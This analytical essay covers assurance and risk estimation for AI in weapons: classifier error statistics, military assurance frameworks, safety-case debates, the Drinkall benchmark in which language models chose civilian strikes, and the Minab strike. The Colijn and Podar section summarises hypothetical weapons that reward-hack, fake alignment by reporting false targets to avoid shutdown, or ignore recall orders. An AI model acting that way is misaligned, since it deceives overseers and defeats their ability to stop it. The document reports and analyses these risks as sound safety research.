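Experienced developers and careful data labelling make a low error rate more plausible, but nobody knows how to derive a factor of 4,000 from good practice. A classifier that mislabelled 1 friendly track in 10,000 would pass the same test 74% of the time, and its expected losses would be 400 times the target.

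### What military frameworks ask for

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work in the US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, propose an assurance case for the department in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. The case's main claim is that the system, used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. A programme first writes down its claims and how reviewers will judge them, then tests and improves the system until the appropriate people accept the case. After fielding, it monitors the system and reassesses it at regular intervals and after major changes.

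The proposal could bring together reviews that now happen separately. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that checks a robot's software for known weaknesses and a safety board that checks its mechanics. Neither group notices that a manipulated sensor input could make the robot move dangerously. But the proposal's main claim combines safety with effectiveness, and an assessor should keep the two separate.

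Kapusta and colleagues leave each programme and its parent organisation to set the acceptable level of risk, choose the assessment methods and divide responsibilities, so their framework produces no risk figure of its own. They include no worked application and say that practical use will require more detail.

The US Army's proposal changes the hazard analysis itself. In slides published by DSIAC, Laurence Mutuel of the Aviation and Missile Command's safety office describes a composite risk assessment, which considers the risks of the equipment together with the risks of how soldiers use it. Analysts would add STPA, the method that traces unsafe commands, to the usual hazard analysis. The office has also begun revising its rules on severity, software control, level of rigor and defect assessment to cover AI. Mutuel expects to handle systems ranging from those that advise people to those whose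 decisions a person can override, which would include the air-defence system with its human veto.

The slides give no formula for composite risk and no risk figure. They report one application of STPA, to the Army's future helicopters and the drones they launch, which identified missing interfaces and produced new test cases. This is useful evidence that STPA finds problems, but the slides don't show how much safer the aircraft became. Mutuel concludes that such methods offer "an avenue but not a complete solution".

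British policy is more demanding. Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires staff across the ministry to define the conditions in which the AI will operate, set performance targets, and demonstrate that the AI meets them with a confidence that matches the risk of failure. They must also keep monitoring the AI in use. The policy forbids adopting AI where "assurance risk", the risk that comes from weaknesses in the assurance process, is too high.

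It does not define "too high" or require a failure probability. Each use of AI receives an ethical risk rating, from minor to critical, based on impact and likelihood, and the rating determines who must approve the use. The ministry's toolkit for this assessment is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying a set of military ethics cards. Outsiders therefore can't check how an official would rate the air-defence system.

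The ministry has published no complete case for a weapon under this policy. Its first progress report, the MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), describes implementation as at "a formative stage" and says the MOD is still turning the policy into guidance for specific uses. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the policy in June 2026 and identified eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of the evidence and argument. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* reports that the monitoring duties are not yet concrete contract terms.

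Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes a 2026 handbook from the ministry's Defence AI Centre, which has templates for recording a model's purpose, performance and limitations, and others for the system around it. These records would help make the case for the classifier, but someone would still have to judge whether 3,000 tracks are enough.

### Choices when the number is out of reach

A programme that cannot demonstrate the required error rate can change what it needs to demonstrate, for example by narrowing the conditions in which the system may fire. The MOD tells its staff to limit AI by place, time or function partly because this makes the risks easier to quantify. Suppose the crew keeps the launcher locked except during missile attacks. Over its service life, the battery will then meet only 500 friendly tracks while the launcher is unlocked, instead of 50,000.

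Another option is to add an independent safeguard, such as the launch-blocking circuit. The US Air Force's airworthiness advisory *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) gives some support to this approach for aircraft software. It warns that learned functions typically don't meet all of the Air Force's software verification expectations, so programmes may need special system designs and tailored standards.

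The table shows what these changes would achieve if the classifier had the highest error rate consistent with the test, 1 in 1,000, and operators missed 10% of its errors:

| Change | Expected friendly losses |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Unlock the launcher only during attacks | 0.04 |
| Add a circuit that stops 999 of 1,000 mistaken launches | 0.004 |
| Make both changes | 0.00004 |
| Make both changes, but the circuit stops only 9 in 10 | 0.004 |

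Neither change alone meets the target of 0.001, but the two together meet it easily. However, the first missile of a surprise attack may arrive while the launcher is locked, and the 3,000 tracks would have to represent conditions during an attack, when friendly aircraft may be damaged or flying unusual routes. Even both changes together miss the target if the circuit is less reliable, as the last row shows.

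Programmes can also compare the new system with the one it replaces. The MOD allows an argument that the AI poses no greater risk than the older technology or human decision-making, or that its performance is "Globally At Least Equivalent". This can require much less testing, but the amount depends heavily on the baseline. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. If an assessor treats each sortie as one friendly track, the new system could match that record with a classifier error rate of 1 in 1,600, and 4,800 error-free tracks would demonstrate that rate. If the assessor instead uses the rough figure of 0.8 shootdowns per million observations, the test needs 300,000 tracks.

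Matching the past rate of friendly losses per sortie would still mean 2.5 friendly losses per battery, so the MOD sensibly tells staff to check first whether the existing performance is acceptable. An overall comparison can also hide a transfer of risk, for example from jets to helicopters.

If the system is to be used, the remaining choice is to accept the uncertainty openly. MOD policy requires risk owners to understand this uncertainty and communicate the risks to everyone involved in operating the system. Suppose a base expects an attack within a month, during which the battery would meet 200 friendly tracks. On the test evidence, expected losses that month could be as high as 0.016, or 0.16 if the veto never works. The chance of at least one loss would then be up to about 1 in 60, or 1 in 7 without a working veto. The responsible official could accept that risk in return for protection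 the base needs now. The acceptance should have an end date, so that an emergency decision does not become the permanent safety case.

### Whether a rough number helps

People who favour numbers argue that even a rough estimate makes a decision more rigorous, because to produce one a programme must state how many friendly aircraft it expects to meet and how often it expects operators to catch mistakes. Estimates also allow comparisons like those in the table. Dong and colleagues take this approach in their safety-case template, which, according to Paterson and colleagues, uses fault trees to calculate failure probabilities for learned components.

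Opponents reply that an unsupported number gives false comfort, because people remember the figure and forget the assumptions. Boeing's optimistic prediction for the 787's batteries, which Gregorian and Yoo cite, is an example. Assurance cases do not automatically solve this problem. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists poor treatment of confidence and uncertainty among the published criticisms of them.

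A rough estimate of the error rate can be enough to reject a system, but approving one requires evidence that the rate is low enough. The military safety standard rates the risk of a shootdown as high whether the air-defence classifier mislabels 1 friendly track in 1,000 or 1 in a million, so a thousandfold uncertainty does not change the rating. To get the system approved, the programme must show that the rate is below 2.5 in 10 million, and a guess of 1 in 10 million would fall below that limit without any evidence to support it.

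Rough numbers are therefore useful for setting requirements, comparing designs and finding the assumption that most affects the result, but they should not count as evidence that a system has met its target. An assessor who has to report a figure can give the upper limit that the tests support and state the assumptions behind it, so that readers are less likely to mistake it for reassurance. For the original system, that would be "up to four aircraft, or 40 if the veto fails".

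### Confirmation bias

Another objection is that people who write an assurance case set out to show that the system is safe, so they tend to look for evidence that supports that conclusion. The best-known source of this criticism is Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

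The standard example of a safety case failing to prevent an accident is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the accident, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool", according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). He also found a "culture of paper safety", according to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*.

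Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk but reject some other criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Two of the three helped develop AMLAS, so they have a stake in the method. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list goes further and reports no sign of systematic bias among assessors. He knows companies that submit the same case for the same equipment to both safety-case regulators and civil aviation authorities, which use a different process. This is one person's experience, but it is a fair reminder that other forms of certification can suffer from bias too.

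Leveson also claimed that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson calls this a bold statement in his review of *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. Drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules, so the accident rate alone cannot show that safety cases raised it.

The usual alternative to an explicit argument is a checklist of prescribed tasks, which leaves less room for persuasive writing. A checklist works best where engineers already know which tasks make a system safe. For learned components they mostly don't, and the tasks in the military safety standard reveal little about a network's weights. Paterson and colleagues give this lack of established practice as one reason to require an explicit argument. But a freer argument is harder to judge consistently. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone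 for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from a German research project, reports that different auditors should ideally reach the same result, but that finding objective criteria for accepting a case is a problem.

The most practical remedy is to pay a separate team to argue that the system is unsafe. Leveson's own method, STPA, suits this work because it starts from a loss. For the air-defence system, the team would start with a destroyed friendly helicopter and look for ways this could happen even though the classifier had passed its test. The team should report to the official who accepts the risk, not to the programme manager, whose schedule depends on the findings.

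## What has been published and why there is so little

A team paid to argue that the air-defence system is unsafe would want to know how often similar weapons have fired at friendly aircraft. To find out from published work, the team would need a study with figures for every step from tracking a friendly aircraft to shooting it down. Much of the published work on AI in weapons gives none of these figures, and the rest tends to give only one.

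Two papers from 2025 illustrate the problem. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describe nine risks and give no rate for any of them. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, measured how often language models chose to strike civilian targets, but in a simulated crisis with no weapon attached. The table places them among other published work:

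| Kind of work | Examples | What a risk estimate would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance without data | Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's AI test manual, the British policy JSP 936 | Every measured rate |
| Qualitative hazard lists | Colijn and Podar, the Naval Postgraduate School studies | How often each hazard arises |
| Component accuracy without consequences | Drinkall, the RobustBench tests of image classifiers under attack | What people and weapons would do with a wrong output |
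| Estimates from civilian systems | Pan and colleagues' event rates for self-driving cars, the Liverpool reliability model | Data from military use |
| Full chain from component error to accident | None of the works above | |

These are examples, not the result of a systematic search, so they cannot show how many works of each kind exist. The empty last row is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has done the full calculation. Such a study could be in a classified archive, or in a reliability journal under a title that doesn't make its subject clear.

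Drinkall gives some direct support to the claim that few such studies exist for language models. Earlier simulations measured whether models cooperate or escalate a crisis, but Drinkall knew of none that assessed the legal and moral risks of the targets models choose. Drinkall also found few published tests of models against the law of war. One was a study by Mavi and colleagues, which counted how often models refuse unlawful orders. Drinkall does not claim to have done an exhaustive review and, when introducing a new benchmark, has a reason to stress how little came before it.

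Parts of the chain have been published for other systems. The Patriot investigations give the two ends, the number of sorties and the number of aircraft lost, but not separate error rates for the software and the crews. The aircraft-recognition experiment with West Point cadets measured a middle link, how often people accept wrong advice. Dong and colleagues' safety-case template comes closest in method because it uses fault trees to calculate failure probabilities for learned components, though its worked examples are not weapons. Multiplying figures from all three would produce a number that does not describe any real system.

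### Nine risks and no rates

Colijn and Podar wrote their white paper in response to a draft text from the United Nations group that discusses autonomous weapons. They argue that the draft relies too heavily on testing and human control. The nine risks they describe include opaque decision-making, loss of accuracy as the world changes, and several problems that AI safety researchers study in systems trained to pursue a goal.

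They illustrate most of these with invented scenarios. In *reward hacking*, a system scores well on a measure without achieving what the measure was for. Their example is a weapon meant to reduce the sound of gunfire that starts attacking building sites and fireworks. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system pursues the wrong goal once conditions differ from training, like a drone that should track enemy movements but follows aid convoys. In *deceptive alignment*, a surveillance system behaves well in tests, then reports false targets in service to avoid being shut down for poor performance. In the *stop-button problem*, a weapon ignores a recall order because the order conflicts with its instruction to defend at all costs.

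The nine risks do not apply equally to every learned component. Any classifier can lose accuracy as the world changes, which is known as distribution shift. The stop-button problem arises only in a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. A classifier with frozen weights that only labels radar tracks cannot resist being switched off. The white paper mostly treats all nine risks as properties of autonomous weapons in general, so an assessor has to work out which ones are possible in a particular design.

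Its most interesting argument is that nobody can measure what they do not know to measure. This is true of conditions missing from a test, but testers can count wrong labels without knowing what caused them. If a classifier mislabels 3 of 3,000 friendly tracks drawn at random from real use, that count includes any errors from causes nobody foresaw.

Colijn and Podar conclude that people cannot reliably control autonomous weapons. Their scenarios describe plausible ways for control to fail, and engineers could use them as prompts in a hazard analysis. But the scenarios come without frequencies, so readers cannot tell from them whether a weapon would fail once in ten missions or once in ten million.

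### Rates without a weapon

In Drinkall's benchmark, one language model plays all six fictional countries in a 14-turn crisis in the air. On each turn, every country picks up to three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Another prompt summarises the results and starts the next turn. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each of three models, with ten set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

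Fifteen of the 30 actions are strikes. Five have military targets, such as an airbase. Five have dual-use targets, such as a bridge or a power station, which can be lawful to attack in some circumstances. The other five have civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

| Result | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
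| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 67% | About a third | 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target in a far smaller share of its decisions than the two-thirds that the first row might suggest. If all six countries used all three actions on all 14 turns, each simulation contained 252 actions, and civilian strikes made up about 1.4% of them for LLaMA-3.1 and 0.4% for Gemini-2.5. Both ways of calculating the percentage are valid, but they give very different impressions of the danger.

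The strikes were also heavily clustered, with all of Gemini-2.5's roughly 27 civilian strikes coming from five of its 30 simulations. If the strikes had been independent, about 18 simulations would have contained at least one. The evidence is therefore closer to 30 trials than to 7,560. Five out of 30 is consistent with civilian strikes occurring in anywhere from about 6% to 35% of simulations. LLaMA-3.1 clearly struck civilian targets more often than Gemini-2.5, but there are too few trials to tell whether GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 differed. The region made no clear difference to civilian strikes.

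Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, averaged from three real attacks on similar targets. The figures range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. People testing decision aids would miss this trend if they asked each model only a single question.

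Drinkall acknowledges several limits in the paper. Half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack. Without a human comparison group, the study cannot rule out that officers playing the same game would also have hit some civilian targets. The models were general-purpose versions, which a military would probably adapt before use. Drinkall presents the death figures as a way to compare models and warns against reading them as forecasts.

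To turn the benchmark into a risk estimate, an analyst would need to know how often commanders ask a model for targets, how often they approve a bad suggestion and what the weapon then does. The benchmark also measures a battle-management aid, so its results don't apply to a radar classifier, which makes a different kind of mistake.

### Secrecy and control of the data

Secrecy is the most obvious reason for the lack of published estimates. In 2022, GAO reported that the Department of Defense's inventory of AI projects left out classified ones. In 2025, it noted that the department is exempt from the public inventory that other agencies must submit. Outsiders therefore cannot list the systems whose error rates they want to know. The military also has a good reason to keep error rates secret, because an enemy could use rates broken down by altitude and weather to decide how to approach.

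Secrecy has not always prevented publication. Within two years of the Patriot shootdowns, the British and American governments had published the main findings, including the numbers of sorties and Patriot units. Publishing how often the system misidentifies peacetime air traffic as hostile would reveal less about how to beat it than those findings did.

Classified assessments may well exist. Any programme that followed the Pentagon's test manual should have some measured error rates, so the lack of public numbers is poor evidence that officials have none. But outsiders cannot check whether the tests were large enough or whether anyone linked the error rates to accidents.

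The October 2026 survey in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* offers a partial view from inside. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the auditors asked ten parts of the department about one selected project each. NPR reports these answers:

- Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
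- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.
- Four said its requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI.

Ten selected projects cannot represent the 378 uses of AI that the department had counted by February 2026, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The six who had identified risks may also have been the most careful. Identifying a risk is not the same as measuring it, and NPR mentions no probabilities. The answers about monitoring matter most here, because if nobody records how a system performs in service, there will be no field error rate, published or classified.

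Contractors' control of data is another obstacle, although the evidence for it is less direct. In December 2025, GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of leading companies, which include giving testers a virtual copy of the product, called a *digital twin*. The policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely left these practices out. The design contractor builds a weapon's digital twin, and government testers without it have to rely more on the contractor's own results. GAO did not count how often contractors had refused access, so its report shows a weakness in the rules but not how much data testers have missed as a result. The department fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

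Even the Pentagon's operational test office does not fully control its own records. It relies on a data repository managed by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre. GAO found that a work stoppage on a support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. An outside researcher would have far less access than the office.

### Counting incidents without counting use

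Calculating an incident rate requires the number of incidents and the number of opportunities for an incident. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report the miles they drove and each time a car left autonomous mode, so Pan and colleagues could calculate rates from outside the companies.

Military AI has no public equivalent. The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), notes that no federal programme comprehensively monitors AI incidents. The count of 378 uses cannot serve as the denominator of an incident rate, because it gives equal weight to a classifier that labels a million tracks a day and one that nobody has switched on.

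This is probably the best-supported explanation for the scarcity. Without both counts, even a skilled analyst can only guess at a rate. Where both are public, as with the Patriot and the self-driving cars, people have worked out rates despite commercial or military sensitivity.

In May 2026, a House Armed Services subcommittee proposed a reporting programme for the Department of Defense as part of the annual defence bill for 2027, H.R. 8800. It would cover events in which an AI system:

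- causes unintended harm, or foreseeably could;
- operates outside its approved limits;
- loses performance to a material degree.

It would also cover exploitable weaknesses. An official chosen by the defense secretary would track the reports and make sure the problems were fixed. Troops, civilian staff and contractors could report in confidence, and contractors would not face adverse contract action solely for reporting in good faith.

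The programme would be much more informative if it included events that *could* cause harm. At an error rate of 1 friendly track in 1,000, the air-defence system would be expected to misidentify 50 friendly tracks as hostile but shoot down only four friendly aircraft. If the programme recorded only losses, it would have four events to study instead of 50, and would get them after people had died.

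The published description does not mention a count of how often each system is used. Suppose the programme received 12 reports about the air-defence classifier in a year. That would be about 1 error in 4,200 tracks if 20 batteries had each tracked 2,500 friendly aircraft, but 1 in 42,000 if 200 batteries had. Reporting habits would also affect the figures, since a unit that reports every veto would look worse than a careless one that reports nothing.

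Wiley warns that the duty could make contractors reluctant to share unfinished models and could slow the adoption of AI. The firm advises contractors, so its view partly reflects theirs, but the concern is reasonable because the draft does not define all the harms it covers. Narrower definitions and separate rules for models still in development would help.

The full committee was due to consider the bill on 4 June 2026. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged Congress to add protections to the bill. It is unclear whether the bill still included the reporting programme by then, so an assessor should treat the programme as a proposal.

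### Difficult methods and adaptive enemies

Immature methods only partly explain why so few estimates have been published. Demonstrating an error rate as low as 2.5 in 10 million is expensive, and the Pentagon's test manual does not yet cover reinforcement learning or generative AI. The difficulty of the mathematics is a good reason for the lack of low estimates, but existing methods can produce rough ones. Fault trees are decades old, and anyone who tests a system on 3,000 labelled tracks and finds no errors can publish an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on its error rate.

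Because enemies adapt, no one can completely estimate wartime risk. Testers can still measure how often the classifier mislabels airliners in routine peacetime operation, as long as they state that the published figure excludes attacks. Adaptive enemies probably limit publication more by giving the military its reason for keeping results secret than by making risk hard to estimate.

### Fewer testers and the case for speed

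Measuring risk takes people who know both weapons and statistics, and the Pentagon has recently had fewer of them. In May 2025, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the operational test office to cut its civilian workforce. GAO gives the number of authorised civilian positions before and after:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
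| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| All other positions | 46 | 17 | 25 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 over roughly the same period. Even so, there were nearly four programmes for each civilian position in January, up from about three before the cuts. Some of those positions are administrative, and the figures leave out military staff.

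The office's action officers, who assess individual weapons, told GAO that they had been assigned more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They also worried that the services could use a faster acquisition route, the "middle tier", to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. The officers had just lost most of their colleagues and had an interest in saying that the work was suffering, but GAO itself also found that the cuts limited the depth and breadth of oversight.

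AI specialists are also scarce. NPR reports that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps teach staff the department's guidelines, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that some officials at federal agencies had difficulty finding technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals, and that the agencies did not regularly collect lessons from past purchases.

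Little had been published before the 2025 cuts, so they cannot have caused the scarcity, although they could easily prolong it. The longer-standing shortage of people who understand AI is a better explanation for the earlier years, but it is hard to say how much better because there is little public evidence of how many such people weapon programmes employed.

The Pentagon defends the changes as a way to get good weapons to troops sooner. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential" functions in the test office that hindered rapid deployment. He expected the reorganisation to save $300 million a year. GAO agreed that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. The complaint about slowness also has some basis, since GAO found that the average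 time major programmes expected to take to deliver a first usable capability rose from 10 years in 2019 to about 12 in 2025.

In a January 2026 speech, Hegseth called it "unacceptable" that the department worked in cycles of months and years. If a rival fields a working system first, the delay could lead to more deaths than the defects that another year of testing would have found. Nobody has published the figures needed to settle this for AI, but the argument is worth taking seriously, particularly for defensive systems such as the air-defence battery.

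The need for speed is a much stronger argument against long tests before fielding than against keeping records afterwards, because logging each label and each veto need not delay anything. A department that fields systems sooner also has more reason to find out quickly which of them are dangerous. GAO makes a related point in the October report, that responsible development is meant to let troops adopt AI "quickly and confidently".

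The pressure for speed seems to affect what people measure. The department's January 2026 strategy set new timelines for AI and called for metrics of its effect on the mission. Those metrics sound closer to measures of effectiveness than of safety. A programme could report that its software doubled the number of targets found per day without counting how many of the additional targets were civilian.

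### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The strike became the main subject of that year's argument about AI in targeting.

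Much of the argument concerns Maven, a Pentagon AI project that began in 2017. It identifies objects in images and video and directs analysts to what looks significant. EconoTimes reports that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the school site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike. The headline overstates this, since the officials named AI as one of several causes.

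The Pentagon opened its inquiry into the Iran school strike in March. It had not released the results by July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. They were still unpublished in late October, so AI's part in the strike remains unresolved.

At least three explanations are possible, and they would require different remedies. Maven might have misidentified the building in good, recent data. It might have correctly processed data that were years old. Or its recommendation might have been one of many and no less reliable than usual, but people had only minutes to check a target when they once had hours. Only the first is a classification error. Analysts without Maven might also have relied on the old imagery, in which case the software added less risk than the death toll suggests.

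David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, the software's role remains unclear, because a person can approve a wrong recommendation. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The protection that approval provides, like that of the operator's veto in the air-defence system, depends on the share of errors that people catch, and there is no public figure for the share that Maven's users catch.

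The strike also doesn't establish an error rate. If Maven recommended 1,000 targets in the campaign and this was its only such mistake, the observed rate would be 1 in 1,000, but if it recommended 20,000, the rate would be 1 in 20,000. Even with a known total, a single error leaves the rate very uncertain. For 1 error in 1,000 recommendations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180.

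That calculation assumes that investigators would have heard of every similar mistake. But a mistaken strike on an empty warehouse, or a bad recommendation that an analyst rejected, would be much less likely to make the news. The calculation is also biased in the other direction, since people are calculating a rate for this campaign because something terrible happened in it. To make a first rough estimate, the Pentagon would have to review a random sample of Maven's recommendations, including the rejected ones, and count how many were wrong.
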